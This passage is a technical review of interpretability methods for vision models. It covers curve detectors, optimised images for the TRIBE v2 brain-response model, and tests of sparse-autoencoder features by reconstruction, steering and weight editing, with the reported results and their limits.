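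*Zoom In* also describes neurons in the same network that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which may help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected such neurons, and say that all seven methods would work for them with small changes. Several of the methods take much more effort for a neuron that detects dog heads. No single label would pass the tests for a polysemantic neuron, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

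Curve detectors appear in many networks. Olah and colleagues found them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a vision transformer that also builds them from line detectors. They are therefore less likely to be an accident of InceptionV1, but they may still be easier to understand than most units in the same network.

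Later research suggests that single neurons don't fully explain even how the network detects curves. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curve orientations between those the known neurons detect. One neuron that responds to curves at two angles split mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. When Gorton made the autoencoder sparser, the combined feature weakened and the other two grew stronger.

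In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used the curve neurons to test a new method because they knew what it should find. The method learns blocks of directions instead of single ones. One 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every angle. As they rotated a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop. They split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn, and the first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation.

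A simple calculation shows how a neuron with a narrow range could draw on such a loop. Let δ be the angle between a curve and the neuron's preferred orientation. If the neuron adds the three waves in equal amounts, its input is

cos δ + cos 2δ + cos 3δ

This is 3 when δ is zero, about 1.4 at 30 degrees and −1 at 60 degrees, which a ReLU would set to zero. Several neurons with different preferred angles could therefore sample the same loop. On this account, each optimised image correctly shows a curve, but ten images give the false impression that the network has ten separate features.

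### Optimised images for a model of the brain

TRIBE v2 is a model that uses video, sound and text to predict functional MRI results at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. Functional MRI is a scanning method that uses blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for seven visual areas whose preferred stimuli neuroscientists had studied for decades. They argue that if an image for the face area contains a face, the model has learned something about how the brain is organised, which good predictions alone do not show.

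The video input passes through V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, before it reaches TRIBE v2. Bladon and Bent kept both networks fixed and maximised

(average activation in the target area) − (average activation elsewhere) − 0.001 · ‖S‖²

where S contains the strengths of the image's waves. The second term is necessary because the model's predictions for neighbouring areas tend to rise together. The third discourages fine noise. They used no image generator, which might have supplied a face by itself. They made five grey images for each area from different random starts, with 3,000 steps each and the same settings throughout. The model expects video, so they presented each image as 64 identical frames.

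The table compares the images with the known preferences. The activations come from the image that activated each target area most. An activation of zero is roughly the average response.

| Target area | Known preference | What the images contain | Activation in target | Highest activation in another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges at particular angles | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 | 0.123 (V2) |
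| V2 | Contours and textures | Patterns much like those for V1 | 0.138 | 0.158 (V1) |
| V3 | Contours and textures on a larger scale | Larger patterns | 0.179 | 0.251 (V4) |
| V4 | Curvature, parts of shapes and colour | Curves two to three times as large as V1's patterns | 0.292 | 0.144 (face area) |
| MT | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 | 0.152 (face area) |
| Face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements | 0.339 | 0.189 (MT) |
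| Place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | 0.132 (V4) |

The face area gave the clearest match. The increase in scale from V1 to V4 also fits what neuroscientists know, but the images for V2 and V3 each activated a neighbouring area more than their own. Bladon and Bent name V3 as the only exception of this kind, although their figures show the same for V2. The images for the place area did not look like places, and the researchers declined to interpret them as architecture.

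The streaks for MT are harder to judge. Bladon and Bent interpret them as frozen motion, like a long-exposure photograph, and call this their most surprising result because a still image contains no movement. Their interpretation is plausible because photographs of moving things activated the human motion area in earlier brain scans. But the experiment cannot separate a response to real motion from a response to streaks; doing so would require optimising a video.

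### The strongest image and the clearest face

The best image for the face area activated it at 0.339, about four times as much as a photograph of a face did (0.080). The ratio is only a rough guide, because Bladon and Bent used just one photograph and one drawing. The best streak image for MT and the best image for V4 also activated the face area much more strongly than the photograph did, at 0.152 and 0.144. One possible reason is that 64 identical grey frames are unlike the video on which TRIBE v2 trained. Whatever the reason, a high activation in the model's face area does not mean that the image contains a face.

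The image that activated the face area most was also not clearly the most face-like of the five. Bladon and Bent conclude that activation is a poor guide to how recognisable an image is, and recommend choosing representative images by eye. They disclose in the caption of their main figure that they replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face they had ever produced. Choosing by eye is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the figure weaker evidence that the method produces faces, because they chose that image for looking like one.

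Prior knowledge may also have affected the settings. A colour version reached almost the same activation as the grey one, 0.343, but it had a layer of fine coloured texture over the face. Bladon and Bent preferred grey because they considered its activation a more faithful measure of the response to a face. Their choice removed a pattern that the model responds to, partly because the pattern did not fit what they expected the area to prefer. However, they applied the same settings to all seven areas rather than adjusting them to get a suitable picture for each one.

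### Checks that do not depend on reading the pictures

Researchers can test the model's preferences without optimising anything. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), which introduced TRIBE v2, simulated standard experiments neuroscientists use to locate brain areas and compared the predictions with real scans. As *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes, the model did well at predicting responses to faces in the face area and to places in the place area. The original tests did not cover responses to motion in the motion area.

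For faces, the optimised images agree with the independent evidence. For places, the model has the expected preference but the images do not show it, so the fault probably lies with the method. Without the other tests, someone might have concluded from the lines in the images that the model had failed to learn about places. For motion, the original tests offer no comparable support, so the claim that the images show frozen motion depends more on the viewer's interpretation.

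A more demanding test is to show the images to people in a scanner. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this with a different model, which predicts brain activity from the activations of Inception V3. They optimised images for five brain areas and showed them to two people. In both people, four of the five areas responded more to the images optimised for that area than to those optimised for other areas. The difference was statistically significant in three areas for one person, but only in the face area for the other. They then made images from the predicted responses of four people and showed these images to four others. The difference was significant in the face area, a body area and V3, but not in a scene area.

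These results show that some optimised images affect real brains roughly as the model predicts. The TRIBE v2 study did not test this. The results do not show which part of an image caused the response, and Shinkle and Lescroart acknowledge that their descriptions of the images are qualitative.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) is more cautious about similar images from another brain model. It pairs them with the photographs that the model predicts will activate each area most. These photographs show faces and people for the face area, and buildings and other scenes with many straight lines for the place area. The 20 highest-ranked photographs for each area produced measured responses 1.3 to 1.7 standard deviations above that area's average. Even so, the paper concludes only that the optimised images show which image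 statistics the model associates with each area, not that the model represents faces or scenes as categories.

### Knowing the answer in advance

When a brain area's preferences are already known, people can see when a method fails, as it did for the place area. But knowing the preferences also affects how people interpret the images. The images for MT and the place area were both made of lines. Someone who knows that MT responds to motion can easily see streaks as movement, but without the label they might see hair, grass or an explosion. If the labels had been swapped, a viewer might have interpreted the place area's diagonal lines as motion and MT's converging lines as a street receding into the distance.

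One way to reduce this bias would be to remove the labels from all 35 images and ask people who know the seven areas to match each image to an area. Guessing would be right about one time in seven. The test should use every image the method produced, without replacing unclear ones. A second group could describe the images without knowing that the images were related to the brain. If they mentioned faces for the face area and movement for MT, their descriptions would be much stronger evidence, because the labels could not have influenced them.

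## Sparse features in recent vision models, checked by changing them

Bladon and Bent could compare their images with decades of brain research, but nobody knows as much about the thousands of features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a vision transformer. Researchers therefore usually label these features by looking at top images. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that researchers should also be able to test an explanation with controlled experiments. Several teams have since strengthened or weakened individual features to see what changes. This can resolve some of the ambiguities that top images leave, but the resulting pictures and descriptions have errors of their own.

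### Where a feature is active and what activates it

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches and represents each one as a list of activations. An autoencoder trained on these lists gives every feature a separate activation for each patch. In early layers, a feature is often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so a viewer can learn little about it from the whole photograph. One first-layer feature in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits the patch grid rather than falling across several patches. The photographs that activate it most might show a dog and a kitchen, with the relevant corner filling one of about 200 patches in each.

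The researchers therefore looked at each feature's top patches as well as its top images, and labelled about 6,600 features from all layers of three vision transformers. Seen this way, the early features were consistently interpretable. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret, because some represent things like the narrow space between two objects.

In later layers, where patches have exchanged information, the top patch can also mislead. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one picture, it is most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation back to the input with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. They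 also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, very few features were most active away from the image content that triggered them, but in layer 22 about 14 per cent were.

They checked the tracing by starting with a blank image and pasting in patches of the original. Adding patches in the order given by the tracing restored much more of the feature's activation than starting with the patches where the feature was most active. This is better evidence than a heat map alone, although a few patches on a blank background are unlike anything in the training data.

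Even when a heat map marks the right location, it can remain unclear what the feature represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two features with nearly identical top images and heat maps, though one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

Gu and colleagues' method, RecSAEI, changes a feature and turns the altered activations back into an image. They applied it to DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, another general-purpose vision model. Each image has 256 patches, with 1,024 activations per patch. The autoencoder describes these activations using a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 32 of which are active in a typical patch.

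Let h be a patch's activations, z the feature's activation there and w the feature's direction. The method multiplies z by a factor γ:

h_new = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and 4 makes the feature four times as strong. Suppose a patch has only two activations, h = (5, 2), and a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. Removing the feature gives (3.8, 0.4), and quadrupling it gives (8.6, 6.8). Gu and colleagues add this change to the original activations instead of using the autoencoder's reconstruction, because the autoencoder's errors would also alter the picture. They change only the patches that account for 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, and always at least four patches.

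The altered patches then pass through the vision model's last layer, and a decoder turns the output into an image. The decoder is a separate network trained to rebuild photographs from the vision model's activations while the vision model stayed fixed. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) introduced this design, and Gu and colleagues took their decoders from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

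A viewer can then compare two versions of the same photograph, one with the feature weakened and one with it strengthened. The top images for one bird feature showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose, its prominence or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour.

To produce a description of a feature, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, four pictures for each example: a photograph that strongly activates the feature, a heat map of that activation, and reconstructions with the feature reduced and increased. They asked it to describe in one sentence the property that both the heat map and the changes in the reconstructions indicated. In some versions, they also gave it photographs that activate the feature very little.

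### Predicting which of two photographs activates a feature more

They tested the descriptions by having GPT-5.6-Terra use them to predict which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The vision model represented the two photographs in each pair very similarly overall, but one activated the feature less than 15 per cent as much as the other.

For 200 bird features and 1,000 pairs, descriptions based on top photographs and heat maps gave the right answer in 62.9 per cent of cases. Descriptions that also drew on the reconstructions scored 64.7 per cent. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.8-point gain could be due to chance. When the descriptions also drew on low-activation photographs, adding the reconstructions did not improve the score, which was 67.3 per cent without them and 67.1 per cent with them. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single sentence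 cannot hold all the extra information.

In a larger test, GPT-5.6-Terra received the pictures instead of a description. The test covered 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and vision model. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset and model | Top photographs | Top + reconstructions | Top + low-activation photographs | All three |
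|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

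The reconstructions improved on top photographs in seven of the eight rows, but by an average of only 0.8 points across all eight. Low-activation photographs helped in every row, by an average of 5.0 points, and they need no decoder. Part of this advantage may come from the elimination shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in human experiments, although the close match between the two test photographs makes the shortcut harder to use.

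The gains from reconstructions were mostly larger for birds and cars than for ImageNet. This fits Gu and colleagues' argument that interventions are most useful for separating properties that tend to occur together. But accuracy also depends heavily on which features are tested. With top photographs and heat maps, accuracy was 63.4 per cent on one set of 200 bird features and 70.6 per cent in another test of the same size, a far bigger difference than the reconstructions made. A language model gave all the answers, so the results do not measure how much the reconstructions would help people.

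### What the decoder adds and loses

Some of the detail in a reconstruction may come from the decoder, as with a diffusion model. Researchers train decoders of this type by penalising differences from the original photograph, both in the pixels and in a measure of visual similarity, and by rewarding images that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs (*RAE-AR*, 2026). That reward encourages the decoder to add plausible detail where the activations do not specify any. Singh and colleagues found that reconstructions improve greatly when the decoder receives the sum of several layers' activations. Gu and colleagues used the version that receives only the last layer's activations, so their decoder probably had to fill in more detail.

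*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the decoder can matter by giving identical activations from an image generator to different decoders. The images had an FID (lower is better) of 27.73 with a standard decoder and 1.92 with one trained to tolerate more variation. The paper deliberately used activations that the standard decoder was not trained for, so ordinary edits may not cause such a large failure. Still, a viewer who saw only the standard decoder's images could easily have blamed the activations for their poor quality.

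Gu and colleagues tested their reconstructions by feeding them back into the vision model. When they changed a single patch feature, its activation in the new image moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. In roughly a third of cases, the new image did not raise or lower the feature's activation as intended, and a viewer cannot tell which images these are. This may be one reason the reconstructions added so little in the prediction test.

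The results were better for features of the class token, a separate list of activations that summarises the whole image and contributes more directly to predictions. The decoder cannot take this token as input, so Gu and colleagues used activation × gradient to find the patch features that most affected it, and changed many of them together. The class-token feature then moved in the intended direction 87.0 per cent of the time.

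Large changes can push activations outside their normal range. In the example with two activations, if the decoder's training data had no values above 7, it would not have been trained to draw (8.6, 6.8). Gu and colleagues saw a severe case when they changed the patches directly along the gradient instead of using sparse features. The target's activation rose by 342.5 inside the network, but when they drew the image and fed it back in, the activation was 18.5 lower than at the start. A change of the same size using 256 sparse features raised the activation by 99.8 inside the network and 33.9 after redrawing. Sparse features were clearly more reliable, but about two thirds of their effect still disappeared after redrawing.

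Such departures can affect the conclusions of any experiment that changes activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found them with a wide range of methods. They are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can activate a pathway that the network does not use on real inputs and still produce the result the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows the true mechanism in a real network, so researchers can't tell from a successful intervention whether the departure was harmless or activated such a pathway.

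### Describing a feature from a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) interpret features without an image decoder. They use vision-language models, in which a language model receives a vision model's output. They give the vision model a plain white image, add one feature's direction to the activations at every position in one layer, and ask the language model to describe what the image highlights. If the feature represents branches, the answer should mention branches even though the image is blank.

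The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the vision models of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To evaluate a description of a feature, they used an image generator to make pictures from it and measured how strongly those pictures activated the feature. The table gives the chance that such a picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does.

| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
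|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top photographs with heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| The same, with the feature strengthened | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The blank image gave the worst descriptions, and strengthening the feature while the language model processed the top photographs gave the best. For Gemma 3, Ferrando and colleagues also tested the blank image with random directions of the same length added. These scored 0.439, compared with 0.691 for real features in the same test, so the descriptions depend on the feature.

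The blank image can help when the top photographs share a distracting subject. For one feature, the description based on photographs was a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while the blank image produced a description of thin, tangled branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 Gemma 3 features for which the two methods differed most on another measure. For 125 of them, the description based on photographs and heat maps named an animal, while the one from the blank image indicated the background. Strengthening the feature while showing the photographs only reduced this number to 116. Because Ferrando and colleagues chose extreme cases, these figures do not show how common the problem is.

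The language model can also invent content. When Ferrando and colleagues showed the blank image without adding any feature, the two smaller Gemma 3 models described a white space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. They used the largest model for their main Gemma experiments because description quality improved with size. A bird in a description could therefore come from the language model rather than the feature, even though the descriptions are informative on average. One safeguard would be to repeat the request with several random directions and distrust anything that keeps appearing.

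### Measuring the effect on classification

None of these descriptions establishes how the network uses a feature. *SALVE* tests that by permanently changing a classifier's weights. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, with an autoencoder trained on the layer before the output. For a feature that was most active on golf balls, the optimised image showed a golf ball's texture, and a heat map located the feature in a photograph. To suppress a feature, the method replaces each weight w in the final layer with

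w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's contribution to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. The result was almost the same with ten autoencoders trained from different random starts, although each had learned a different set of features.

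This is good evidence that the classifier depends on that direction to recognise churches, but weak evidence for any particular account of what the direction represents. The feature was the one most active on church photographs, so suppressing it would probably harm that class whether it represented steeples or old stone. An adapted version of ROME, an editing method that needs only the activations from one example photograph and no sparse features, was about as effective. Suppressing the feature also weakens every other feature that shares the affected activations. On a dataset with 100 classes, the features overlapped more, and strong edits also disturbed other classes.

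Another experiment in *SALVE* shows that the photographs that most activate a feature may not reveal how it affects classification. Suppressing a "tower" feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, even though the feature's top photographs included both churches and tower-like petrol pumps. This may be because the classifier can also recognise churches by details such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which the photographs gave no reason to expect.

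Research on language models has found a similar gap between what a feature appears to represent and what changing it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features whose activations match their apparent meaning well are often relatively ineffective at changing the model's output, even when they seem relevant. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of an intervention can also vary between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

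*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a test of both what a feature represents and how the model uses it. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and a vision transformer had learned to treat graffiti as evidence for "freight car". The researchers looked for similar misleading features in seven classes, using one photograph per class, and removed them. They then measured how well the model distinguished photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the misleading cue. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. If the "graffiti" feature had really represented something else, such as painted metal, removing it would have been less likely to help with photographs of graffiti without a train.
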